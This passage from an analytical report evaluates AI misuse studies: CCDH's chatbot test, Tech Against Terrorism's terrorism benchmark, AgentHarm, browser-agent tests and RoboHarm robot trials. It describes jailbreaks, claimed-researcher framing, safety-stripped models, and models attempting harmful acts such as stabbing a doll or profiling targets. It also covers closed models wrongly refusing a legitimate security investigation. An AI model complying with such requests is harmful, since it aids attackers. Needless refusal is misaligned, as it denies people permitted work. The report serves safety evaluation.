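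The answers also fall short of an operational plan. Two practical questions might yield a location and some advice on a weapon, but not a time or a sequence of steps, and a 13-year-old would still have to obtain the weapon. What the user has after four questions can fairly be called "more detailed," but not a "plan." GAO's 12-hour figure covers much fuller plans, so the difference between minutes and hours doesn't show that one set of chatbots worked faster than the other.

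### What a search would have given

The researchers did not test a search engine. If they had scored one by the same rules, it would probably have done about as badly as Perplexity, which is built around web search. A search engine will give anyone a school's published map, the address of a politician's office or a list of shops, and it will not usually refuse because of what the same person searched for earlier.

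The chatbots may therefore have added little beyond convenience when answering the questions about places. Their advice on weapons is harder to assess. A chatbot can compare several options for the user's stated purpose and offer to go further, as ChatGPT did when it proposed a chart of the injuries that different materials cause. Someone relying on search would have to find and compare several pages himself, which might take ten minutes or might be too difficult for him. The study did not measure that difference, so it provides no evidence for or against uplift.

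Google made a version of this argument in its reply. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that in an internal review, the current Gemini model gave nothing actionable "beyond what can be found in a library or on the open web" in response to the vast majority of prompts. This standard is looser than CCDH's, since it would pass a reply containing a campus map, which CCDH would count as a failure. It also doesn't cover the failure the researchers set out to find. Giving a map to a boy who has just been talking about school shootings is a lapse of judgment even if the map is public.

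### The companies' replies and the lack of a retest

OpenAI called the study misleading. That criticism has some support, both because the scoring puts public maps and advice on weapons in the same category and because of the claims about plans made within minutes. Neither problem accounts for the conversations in which ChatGPT answered a question about causing injuries. The Daily Perspective contrasted ChatGPT's refusal rate of 37.5 percent with the 100 percent that OpenAI had reported for its own testing. Both numbers could be accurate if OpenAI's test used openly violent requests, which are much easier to recognize than a request for a map.

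Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, and Microsoft reported a fix. Google and OpenAI said that newer models had replaced the ones tested. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service.

A newer model may not be safer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to safe answers, CCDH repeated prompts from *Fake Friend* and scored 53 percent of the replies as harmful, up from 43 percent for the older model. It is also unclear what Meta and Microsoft fixed. A company can block 18 known scripts without making its chatbot better at following the direction of a conversation, and a test would need new scripts to detect that improvement.

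CCDH has not published such a test of *Killer Apps*. It intended to test new models as they appear, according to minutes of the May briefing in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). In September, CCDH's *Help Protect Kids Online* still cited the eight-in-ten result, by then based on conversations at least nine months old. In the closest later work, the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, tested whether 11 chatbots can radicalize users who bring them a grievance, as Jankowicz (2026) describes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. *Killer Apps* touched on that danger only in the seven replies from Character.AI.

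## A counter-terrorism benchmark: stated purpose, refusals and the search-engine comparison

CCDH's researchers never asked the practical questions without the warning signs, so they could not tell how much those signs had changed the chatbots' answers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, made that comparison in 2026. It built a benchmark (a fixed set of requests and scoring rules for comparing models) and sent models the same request with different stated reasons for asking. It also compared their answers with web search results, which neither CCDH nor GAO had done.

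The organization published a pilot in July and a larger run in October. Earlier work had used much weaker chatbots. In a 2024 West Point study, researchers sent ten requests to five platforms, mostly with jailbreaks, and half of the 2,250 responses were relevant to the request. Developers publish little about their own tests in this area. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found that OpenAI lists extremism as a category of disallowed content in its documentation for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic mentions it as a red-team scenario in its documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines the term there.

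### One question, one answer

The pilot covered 27 models: 23 open-weight and four closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's own service. Two of the 27 were stripped models that outsiders had made and published. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests covering 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism in its catalog (151 in its own announcement, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026)).

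Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. The testers used no jailbreaks and did not try again after a refusal. They called the questions "single-shot" prompts. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) wrongly said this term means showing the model an example of the task first.

Tech Against Terrorism describes the results as a conservative floor. That is reasonable for a persistent user, since both platforms in GAO's bomb scenario refused at first and later gave the investigators what they asked for. But people who study terrorism designed the questions, and a beginner might not know what to ask.

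The pilot also had few questions on each kind of misuse. About 2,500 responses from 27 models is roughly 90 per model, and asking one question in three versions for each of the 26 kinds of misuse takes 78 of those. If the testers divided the requests evenly, they had only one or two questions for each kind. That is enough to compare the three versions across the whole set, but it is much weaker support for a claim about a single kind of misuse, where one oddly worded question could change the result.

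### Changing only the stated reason

Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. The user declared that he wanted to cause harm in the first, gave no harmful purpose in the second, and said he was a researcher in the third. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user declared that he wanted to cause harm and 42 percent when he said he was a researcher.

Because nothing else in the request changed, this is good evidence that the stated reason caused the difference. Hadley, the organization's founder and executive director, wrote that framing beats content, which overstates the result. If every model that helped the declared attacker with a request also helped the researcher with it, then 17 percent of requests succeeded with either reason, 58 percent failed with either, and the stated reason made the difference in the remaining 25 percent. For the requests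 where it made no difference, the outcome depended on the subject or on how cautious the model was in general.

The two stripped models also raise these averages, since they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests whatever reason the user gave. If the published rates weight all 27 models equally, removing those two would lower compliance to about 11 percent for declared harm and 38 percent for claimed research. The stated reason therefore probably affected models that still had their safety training more than the published rates suggest.

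The comparison between 17 and 42 percent leaves out the neutral version, which is the most natural way for an attacker to ask. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32 percent of all requests produced usable information. If producing usable information is the same as complying, and each version made up a third of the requests, the neutral rate was roughly 37 percent. In that case, most of the increase from 17 to 42 percent came from leaving out the threat, and claiming to be a researcher added only about five points.

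Whether a model should take a user's stated purpose into account depends on the request. A lecturer on terrorism may need to know how extremist groups raise money, and a model that ignored his purpose would have to either refuse him or help a declared terrorist with the same question. An unverified claim is a much worse reason to provide instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. In The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), Hadley said that a model that refuses a stated terrorist and answers a stated researcher has been made "polite", not safe. That is a fair description of the weapons case, but refusing people who reveal their intentions still has some value, because some real attackers do reveal them.

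### What the refusal rate leaves out

Models fully refused in 57 percent of the pilot's responses. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the requested content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A grader who read only the opening lines would have counted both groups as refusals, for a refusal rate of 72 percent.

The National reported that refusal rates ranged from almost 90 percent for some models to below 50 percent for one leading product. The organization also weighted answers by how serious the help was, so a model that refused often could still score badly if its few lapses concerned the worst subjects. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Publishing a model's weights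 did not in itself make the model more likely to help, as long as nobody had altered it.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection), agentic planning and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes the differences to developers training their models to refuse the questions they expected.

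That is plausible, but some of these requests are also harder to refuse without harming legitimate users. A journalist protecting a source may want the same privacy advice as an attacker avoiding the police, whereas few people have an innocent need for bomb-making instructions. This reason for answering is much weaker when the user has said he intends harm. The gap could matter in practice, because GAO's investigators obtained advice on avoiding police attention as part of both bomb plans.

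A separate test gives some support to the pilot's low refusal rate on firearms, which was about a third. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reported that a request about untraceable guns and suppressors produced dangerous content 68 percent of the time. The two results are similar partly by luck, since the models and scoring differed, but in both tests models often failed to refuse requests on this subject.

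### The search-engine objection

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure what the models added to a web search, because a common objection to tests like this is that a determined person could find the same information online. For each request it compared, an automated agent ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person could have found in public sources in a comparable time. The testers then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also had to assess accuracy, because a detailed but wrong answer gives the user no advantage over a search.

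The organization counted around a third of all responses as giving usable help beyond what an ordinary search would return. On explosives and the four kinds of weapon just listed, 15 of the 27 models at least once gave more help than a search would. Nine models produced answers that the testers judged technically accurate and specific enough to act on.

"At least once" is a weak finding, because a model that rarely beats a search can still do so once across many questions. If each model answered 40 questions on these subjects and had a 2 percent chance of beating the search on each (both figures are invented), the chance of a given model doing so at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent, which is almost exactly 15 out of 27. The result is therefore consistent with models rarely beating a search on these subjects. It is also consistent with a few models doing so often, and the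 two stripped models were probably among the 15. Occasional grading errors would inflate the count too, since one mistake is enough to add a model.

But a rare failure can still matter, because a single answer may solve the problem that was holding an attacker back, and he can ask several models.

The comparison also depends on how well the agent searches and how long it is allowed to take. An agent that collects and combines sources may set a higher baseline than a novice could reach with a search engine, because the novice would have to do that work himself. But the agent may miss material in specialist books or private extremist channels. The phrase "a comparable period" also matters, because a model answers in seconds. Few people could find much in that time, but an attacker with several free weekends could find a great deal. Allowing the search more time would probably reduce the uplift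 measured from the same answers.

Hadley accepts part of the search-engine objection. He told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that models change the "speed, ease and comprehensiveness" of finding it. He also argued that a "coach" who answers questions and encourages the user is more worrying than a manual. This is his best reply to the objection, since a search engine doesn't follow someone's project for weeks and correct his mistakes. But the pilot consisted of single questions, so it provides no evidence about coaching.

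Other researchers DW interviewed were more cautious. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI alone will make them succeed. Yuri Neves, an analyst at Moonshot, which works against online threats, asked whether access to a model makes a qualitative difference when the information is available elsewhere. The benchmark can show that an answer contains more than a set of search results, but not that the extra content would change what someone can do.

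### Why the benchmark measures text

The search comparison is between two sets of written material. No participants tried to plan anything, either with a model or with a search engine alone. The benchmark therefore measures uplift more narrowly than this report has so far, as extra information rather than better performance by a person.

A novice may misunderstand an accurate answer or lack the money and skill to use it. An answer that contains nothing new may still help, because it is easier to follow than the 20 web pages that hold the same facts. The comparison with search makes the benchmark more informative than the level 2 tests described earlier, but only trials with human participants can reach level 4.

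According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that the benchmark's scores show what a model provides but do not establish that anyone could use it.

### The October run

The second run, published on 9 October 2026, was much larger. The organization tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each received 627 requests. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* describes three rounds of more than 200 requests each, in which the user declared terrorist intent, presented the request as a covert operation, or signed it as a safety researcher. The total of 627 would fit 209 requests repeated in each round.

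A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently the model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally.

There is a good case for this strict rule, since one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. In another invented example, a model with a 1-in-500 chance of fully answering each of 300 mass-casualty requests would fail about 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). But the rule groups a model that gives one complete answer with one that answers everything, so the number of models that fail is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could get help from a typical model. Two other LBC figures are more informative. Forty-one models gave four or more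 answers that terrorists could use without further information, and 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had plainly said he was a terrorist.

Coverage of the run sometimes conflated these categories. The National reported that all but two of the models gave information useful for a mass-casualty attack or for building deadly weapons, and that 81 gave a complete answer. But a model could miss a full pass without helping anyone build a weapon, because it could fail on its score alone and the requests also covered subjects such as propaganda and terrorist financing, according to Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026).

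The stated reason again affected how often models answered. Standard models gave usable answers, on average, to just under 2 percent of requests when the user claimed to be a terrorist and 16.9 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher, according to *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?* (2026) from BNT, Bulgaria's public broadcaster. The 13 stripped models in the run answered between 87 and 92 percent of requests.

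| | July pilot | October run |
|---|---|---|
| Declared harm or terrorism | 17% | 1.9% |
| Claimed research | 42% | 16.9% |
| Difference | 25 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 8.9 |

The two runs used different models and different sets of requests, and the pilot's averages probably include its stripped models. The ratio more than tripled while the difference shrank, but neither change shows whether the problem got worse or better. Nor does the fall from 17 to 1.9 percent show that developers improved their safeguards between July and October. In both runs, though, an unsupported claim about the user's profession produced many more answers.

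Entrevue applied the 1.9 percent figure to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the figure is an average over a large group of models, so it is weak evidence about any three of them.

### Stripped models and the end of bypass time

All 13 models that had their refusals removed failed the benchmark in October. The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after the removal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 with its safety training intact and about 3 without it. According to CBS News, the stripped version called one terrorist scheme "clever and concerning" but still gave 20 tactics.

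A score of 3 means that the model answered nearly everything, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A small model from 2024 knows less and makes more mistakes than the leading models of 2026, and removing refusals can degrade its performance further. An attacker might get more help from a few careful questions to a better model that usually refuses than from any number of questions to a weaker model that never refuses.

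Someone who downloads an open-weight model with its refusals already removed needs no time to bypass them. Jailbreaking a closed model takes each attacker time, and the developer can force him to start again by fixing the weakness or banning his account. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and publish the result, and everyone who downloads it skips that stage. If 1,000 people would each have needed 7 hours to find a jailbreak, the published model replaces 7,000 hours of work with the time its maker took, however many people use it. UK AI Security Institute testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one closed system and 7 hours for another, but that difference doesn't affect people using a model without refusals.

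The developer also can't ban these users or warn the police about them. The number of stripped models is growing quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 models stripped by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Some reports said that safety measures can be stripped "within three days". This figure is the average time between the release of an open-weight model and the appearance of a stripped copy online, not the time it takes to bypass the safety measures. Enter.co puts the average at less than three days, down from more than 24 days in 2024. An attacker willing to use a month-old model doesn't have to wait, because a stripped copy is usually already online.

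The model's quality and the equipment needed to run it then limit the attacker. The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer, although somebody could offer a stripped one as an online service. Some stripped models are only months behind the leading ones, according to CBS News. An even older model might be enough for attack planning, since GAO found nothing novel in the details its investigators obtained. To find out, testers would have to check the accuracy of stripped models' answers, which a refusal score doesn't measure.

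### How far to trust the results

In the same CBS News report, Hadley said the organization could run the benchmark for $500. If he meant the whole October run of about 100,000 replies, that is less than a cent per reply. If he meant $500 per model, it is about 80 cents per reply, still too little to pay an expert to read each one. Automated graders therefore almost certainly did most of the scoring. Wu and colleagues found that such graders often accept answers containing deliberate errors, which would make some models look more dangerous than they are. This grading error matters less when measuring the effect of the stated reason, because it should inflate the results for both kinds of user.

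Like CCDH's test, the benchmark can't detect excessive caution, since a model that refused everyone would score 100. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that "abliterated", the usual term for stripped models, should not be equated with "harmful". When OpenAI agents broke into his company's servers, he said, closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, and staff turned to Chinese open-weight models. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but said some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations were incompatible with open research. The organization wants hosting companies to hide stripped models from search results if they fail an independent test, and to require users to verify their identity before accessing them.

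Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, directs the benchmark and is also its main interpreter. He explains the results to the press and has written about what governments should do in response. He is also chief executive of an AI company, QuantSpark AI, and Tech Against Terrorism is asking governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks, including its own. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the measured rates than to his conclusions. His strongest claims are about real terrorists, and he bases them on Tech Against Terrorism's separate tracker of incidents. In the October report, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one chatbot that a self-described Nazi had built on a stripped model and sold.

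Outsiders have so far had little opportunity to check the work. On 8 October, one day before publication, the organization sent its October findings to the companies it named. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, read the report and told WIRED that some of the failures were astonishing, according to Enter.co. He was reacting to the reported results, and testing them would require another team to run the same requests.

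## Tests of whether agents complete harmful tasks

In the chatbot tests, the models produced only text. Testers can also measure how many steps of a harmful task an agent finishes. A jailbreaker said that his agent, in a demonstration called "Agent 47", had searched for a contract killer and profiled possible targets.

That is one man's account of his own agent. Even if it is accurate, a search and a set of profiles don't establish that the agent found a real contract killer, let alone hired one. An outsider would need a complete, timestamped log of his instructions and the agent's actions to confirm the two steps. The log would also show how much of the work he did himself and how fast the agent worked.

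An agent that takes an online advertisement for a hitman at face value would report success, but it may have found a fraudster and brought a killing no closer. A researcher interviewed on Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, counts hiring a hitman on the dark web (sites that people reach through anonymizing software) among the fake phenomena he has investigated. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) analyzes how sellers use language and images to appear legitimate in 24 such advertisements.

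The customers can still be serious. DEF CON's *Kill List* (2025), a talk at a hacker conference, describes how an investigator exploited a flaw in one murder-for-hire site and intercepted the orders. They contained names, addresses, photographs and, in some cases, bitcoin payments, and his team warned the targets directly. Profiles of targets are the more worrying part of the "Agent 47" claim, because an attacker could use them without hiring anybody.

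### How AgentHarm scores an agent

Researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute built a test with fixed tasks and complete logs. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024, contains 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories include violence, terrorism, fraud, cybercrime, harassment and drugs. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended version, and each version comes with and without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440 variants.

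The agent needs between two and eight tools to finish a task, usually in a particular order, because one tool's result contains information required for the next. All the tools are simulated. When the agent "searches the web" or "sends an email", a short program returns a prepared result and nothing leaves the test computer. If the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, the program reports that, and the agent can try again.

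The main result is a harm score from 0 to 100 percent. For each task, the researchers listed conditions, such as sending money to the right account, and the agent gets partial credit for meeting some of them. Ordinary code checks most of the conditions, and a language model grades only narrow points that code can't easily check, such as whether a message is on the right subject. A separate automated judge reads everything the agent wrote and records whether it refused at any point, since an agent may use several tools before it refuses.

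The test needs to measure both refusals and task completion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a task has four conditions, each worth a quarter of the score. The agent must use every necessary tool, use them in the right order, send a message to the address it found, and include the right details. The agent agrees and runs a search, but never opens the page with the address. It makes up an address instead and sends a message with the right details, which reaches no one. The refusal judge records no refusal, so a tester who counted only refusals would call this a successful jailbreak, even though the agent met only the last condition and scored 25 percent.

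The harm score can also mislead on its own. An agent that never refuses but fails every task with a quarter of the credit has an average score of 25 percent, the same as an agent that refuses three tasks in four and completes the fourth perfectly. A jailbreak that removed all refusals could raise the second agent's score to 100 percent but would not help the first, which would need to become more competent.

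Andriushchenko and colleagues found failures of this kind in the logs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, often made up details it should have looked up, and recovered poorly from the resulting errors. It also called tools at the same time when one depended on another's result, or contacted one person when the task required several. GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes, but its safety training sometimes interfered midway. For instance, after starting a harassment task, it might write a respectful message instead of an abusive one.

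### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The researchers first gave the agents the tasks with no jailbreak, then repeated the tasks with a single jailbreak template they had adapted from one for chatbots.

| Model (2024) | Harm score, no jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, no jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
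| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused, so the jailbreak did not raise its score. The jailbreak greatly raised the other three models' scores without making the agents noticeably less competent. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 percent, almost the same as its 82 percent on a parallel set of harmless tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2 percent on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 89.9 percent on the harmless ones. These results are evidence against the common concern that jailbreaks might make a model willing but incoherent.

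These figures come from one attempt at each task. When the researchers ran each task five times with some randomness and kept the best result, the jailbroken GPT-4o's average score rose from 70.7 percent to 83.7 percent. An attacker could also benefit from repeated attempts if he could recognize the best one and the failures had no consequences for him.

A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the jailbroken GPT-4o's score from 72.7 percent to 9.5 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7 percent to 29.4 percent, but barely changed Mistral Large 2's. The researchers had not adapted the jailbreak to this defense, so the instruction might work less well against an adapted one. A company can add such an instruction to its product, but an attacker who builds his own agent will leave it out.

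In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on a later generation of models. With no jailbreak, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 percent, GPT 5.2 scored 10.1 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.8 percent. A jailbreak adapted from the one in the original test raised GPT 5.2's score to 23.7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's to 55.9 percent. The paper also reports scores and refusals for four other models.

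| Model (2026 study) | Harm score, no jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, no jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT 5-mini | 16.0% | 13.2% | 44.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% | 61.9% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% | 47.7% | 0.0% |

The jailbreak eliminated refusals by DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, and more than doubled its harm score. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5-mini refuse more often, perhaps because those models treated the jailbreak itself as a warning sign. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's refusals by 17 points but left its harm score unchanged. Yildirim wrongly groups Gemini 3 Pro with DeepSeek as a model whose score rose sharply.

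GPT 5-mini is the clearest case of a model that often fails to complete the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse. With no jailbreak, it refused 44 percent of the harmful tasks. If the refused tasks earned no credit, it averaged about 29 percent on the rest (16.0 / 0.557), compared with about 75 percent on harmless tasks of the same kind. It may have left out the harmful parts without saying so, as GPT-4o sometimes did, or it may have stopped early. The averages don't distinguish these explanations, but the model would have looked far more dangerous than it was in this test if judged by its refusal rate alone.

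The low scores of the leading models are only somewhat encouraging, because they are better evidence about people who copy an old jailbreak from the internet than about determined attackers. The jailbreak is adapted from one published in 2024, and developers have had plenty of time to train their models against it. Yildirim did not try to improve it for models that resisted, as a determined attacker would. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who do adapt their methods, found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

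Every harmful task in AgentHarm has a harmless counterpart, so the benchmark can also detect excessive caution, which the tests by CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism could not. Yildirim used these pairs to study how information about the user affects agents. A short, ordinary biography at the start of the request generally lowered harm scores, and adding that the user had a mental health condition often lowered them a little further. But both additions also lowered the agents' scores on harmless tasks. GPT 5.2's score on these tasks fell from 62.3 percent to 55.7 percent with the biography, and to 51.9 percent with the added disclosure. A developer who tested only harmful tasks would have mistaken some of this general decline for better judgment.

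### Models that refuse in chat and act in a browser

Models scored high on AgentHarm even without a jailbreak, which suggested that safety training, done mostly on conversations, might carry over poorly to agents. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* by using the same models as chatbots and as browser agents. They paired 100 harmful chat requests with versions that an agent could carry out in a web browser. For example, a request to write a deceptive email became a request to write and send one.

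GPT-4o complied with 12 percent of 100 harmful requests as a chatbot and 74 percent as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case. The eight models tested as browser agents attempted between 10 and 74 percent of the requests. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of them and the agent using OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

The browser agent may have complied more often because the large amount of web page text it sees obscured the harmful request. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adding about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of such text to the chat requests. Compliance stayed far below the browser agent's 74 percent, so length alone did not explain the difference. But they had also changed the wording and added details such as a recipient, so the experiment doesn't isolate the browser as the cause.

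The researchers counted an attempt as a success for the attacker even if the agent did not finish. They had another model judge what the agent typed or did, and when they checked its verdicts by hand, they found some errors in both directions. For 77 of the requests, the agent worked on imitation websites, which had fewer buttons and menus than real ones. The other 23 needed the real internet, and the researchers watched so they could step in. The result is good evidence that an agent may start on a task that the same model would refuse to discuss, but much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

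Two later benchmarks, PropensityBench and MCP-SafetyBench (both 2025), are part of research on how an agent's unsafe behavior depends on details such as tool names or pressure on the agent, according to Yildirim. A different group gave models for controlling robots instructions that involved physical harm, abuse or crime. Every model failed, and most approved a command to take away a disabled person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, Lindahl (2025) reported for Carnegie Mellon University.

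Approval of a harmful task is even weaker evidence of ability than an attempt. PsyPost's *LLM powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* reports that the models in that study also approved threatening office workers with a knife and stealing credit card information. But they rated some impossible tasks as feasible too, including sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. Their approval therefore shows how readily they agree and is a poor guide to what a robot could do.

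### RoboHarm: nearly always willing, often unable

RoboHarm, a test published by the robot-testing company Robocurve on 18 September 2026, measured how often AI models attempted and completed harmful tasks with real objects. Three models each controlled a pair of robot arms in 100 trials, 20 for each of five tasks. One task was to stab a baby doll, and the other four were household hazards, such as heating a pressurized can and pushing a metal tool into a toaster. Robocurve used no jailbreak. Each scene also contained a harmless object, and human reviewers sorted every trial into one of five outcomes, from a refusal on safety grounds to completion, according to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*.

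| Model | Trials | Attempted | Completed | Completed, as share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |

Three AI models controlling robot arms attempted 248 of 300 harmful tasks, or 83 percent, and completed 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. The 97 percent in that headline is the rate for GPT-6 Astra alone, but *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) applied it to all the systems.

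Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 doll trials and attempted all 80 of the others. GPT-6 Astra attempted 19 of the 20 doll trials and completed 17. On the four household hazards, the two models together made 158 attempts in 160 trials and completed 77, just under half. Willingness was close to its maximum there, so nearly all the failures came from lack of skill. (News reports disagree about how many of GPT-6 Astra's three missing attempts were safety refusals, but the answer hardly affects the totals.)

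Completion rates also varied by task. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 16 of 20 trials with the pressurized can and 8 of 20 that required putting a power bank in water, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. With the toaster, it completed 6 of 20 trials and GPT-6 Astra completed 7. The equipment caused some of the failures. A robot arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, and Robocurve scored 22 of those as failures. Excluding the overheated trials raises GPT-6 Astra's completion rate only from 61.9 to 64.5 percent.

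Robocurve attributes MolmoAct2's low completion rate in RoboHarm to limited capability, not safety. Eight days earlier, the same model had completed none of 100 trials in another Robocurve benchmark, on handling stationery. MolmoAct2 turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement and cannot refuse in words. A tester who counted only completed harmful tasks could mistake its inability for caution and rank it as by far the safest of the three models.

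This kind of protection shrinks as models improve. Anthropic's red team has found that newer models control robots better, with steadier progress when a separate program handles the fine movements than when the model controls the robot directly. If GPT-6 Astra had completed all of its attempts, its total would have risen from 60 to 97 with no change in its willingness.

The doll results don't show why Claude Fable 5.1 refused only that task. The doll was the only human-like target, and its instruction was the only one that named a violent act, so either could have caused the refusals. Robocurve used one wording for each instruction, so 20 refusals out of 20 are strong evidence about that wording in that scene but much weaker evidence about violence in general. According to Leong, Robocurve co-founder Jay Chooi noted that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in chat. That fits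 the browser result, though a household hazard is harder to recognize than an openly violent request.

A model may attempt a harmful task without recognizing the danger. In November Robocurve published a follow-up, RoboSpoof, in which five models controlled the robot arms while the researchers altered the camera images. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reported that the models attempted 81 of 300 harmful tasks with the original images, 263 with blurred ones and 291 with images edited to look harmless, such as one that showed the doll as an apple.

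The last of those results shows little about a model's willingness to hurt anyone, because the model was deceived into stabbing what looked like an apple. The results with blurred images are more informative because they suggest that many refusals depended on a clear view of the hazard. The 27 percent attempt rate with the original images is much lower than the rate in RoboHarm, but the models and some of the tasks were different, so the gap isn't evidence that robots became more cautious between September and November.

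In RoboHarm, Claude Fable 5.1's refusals took a median of 23 seconds, and GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the doll took a median of 107 seconds. Unlike the times in GAO's test, the 107 seconds include carrying out the act. But Robocurve had already set up the robot, chosen the target and put the knife on the table, which would take most of an attacker's time.

### From a benchmark task to a real plot

*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 report on agents in wide use, says existing safety benchmarks are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. AgentHarm accepts part of this criticism, saying that its simulated tools make the tasks easier and less realistic. Its tasks use an average of 3.5 different tools and exclude anything that requires action in the physical world. The simulated search immediately gives the agent a usable lead, and no one the agent contacts becomes suspicious, asks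 for proof of identity or calls the police.

The number of steps matters a lot because errors accumulate. If an agent got each step right 95 percent of the time and one mistake ruined the task, it would finish a four-step task 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴) but a 30-step plot only 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰). Both assumptions are invented, and real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. A person can also step in when the agent gets stuck, which AgentHarm doesn't allow because the user sends only one request. An agent that scores high on short tasks could therefore succeed often or fail often on long ones.

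AgentHarm's run time is an equally poor guide to how long the tasks would take in the real world. The main evaluation took about ten minutes because many tasks ran at once and the simulated tools replied immediately. A real seller might take three days to answer an email, no matter how fast the agent works.

None of these benchmarks measures uplift either. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared harmful tasks with harmless ones, and Kumar and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot, but neither team timed people doing the same harmful tasks by hand. Anyone who uses the internet can do many of the steps, such as finding a page and sending a message, so an agent that completes them may save an attacker a few hours without enabling him to do anything new. The agent saves more time if he wants to repeat the task hundreds of times, which a fraudster might but a person planning a single attack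 would not.

Tests of agents most closely resemble real crimes when the whole crime happens on computers, because the agent's real tools are much like the simulated ones. Criminals have already used agents to do much of the work in such crimes.

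## Crimes in which a misled agent did much of the work

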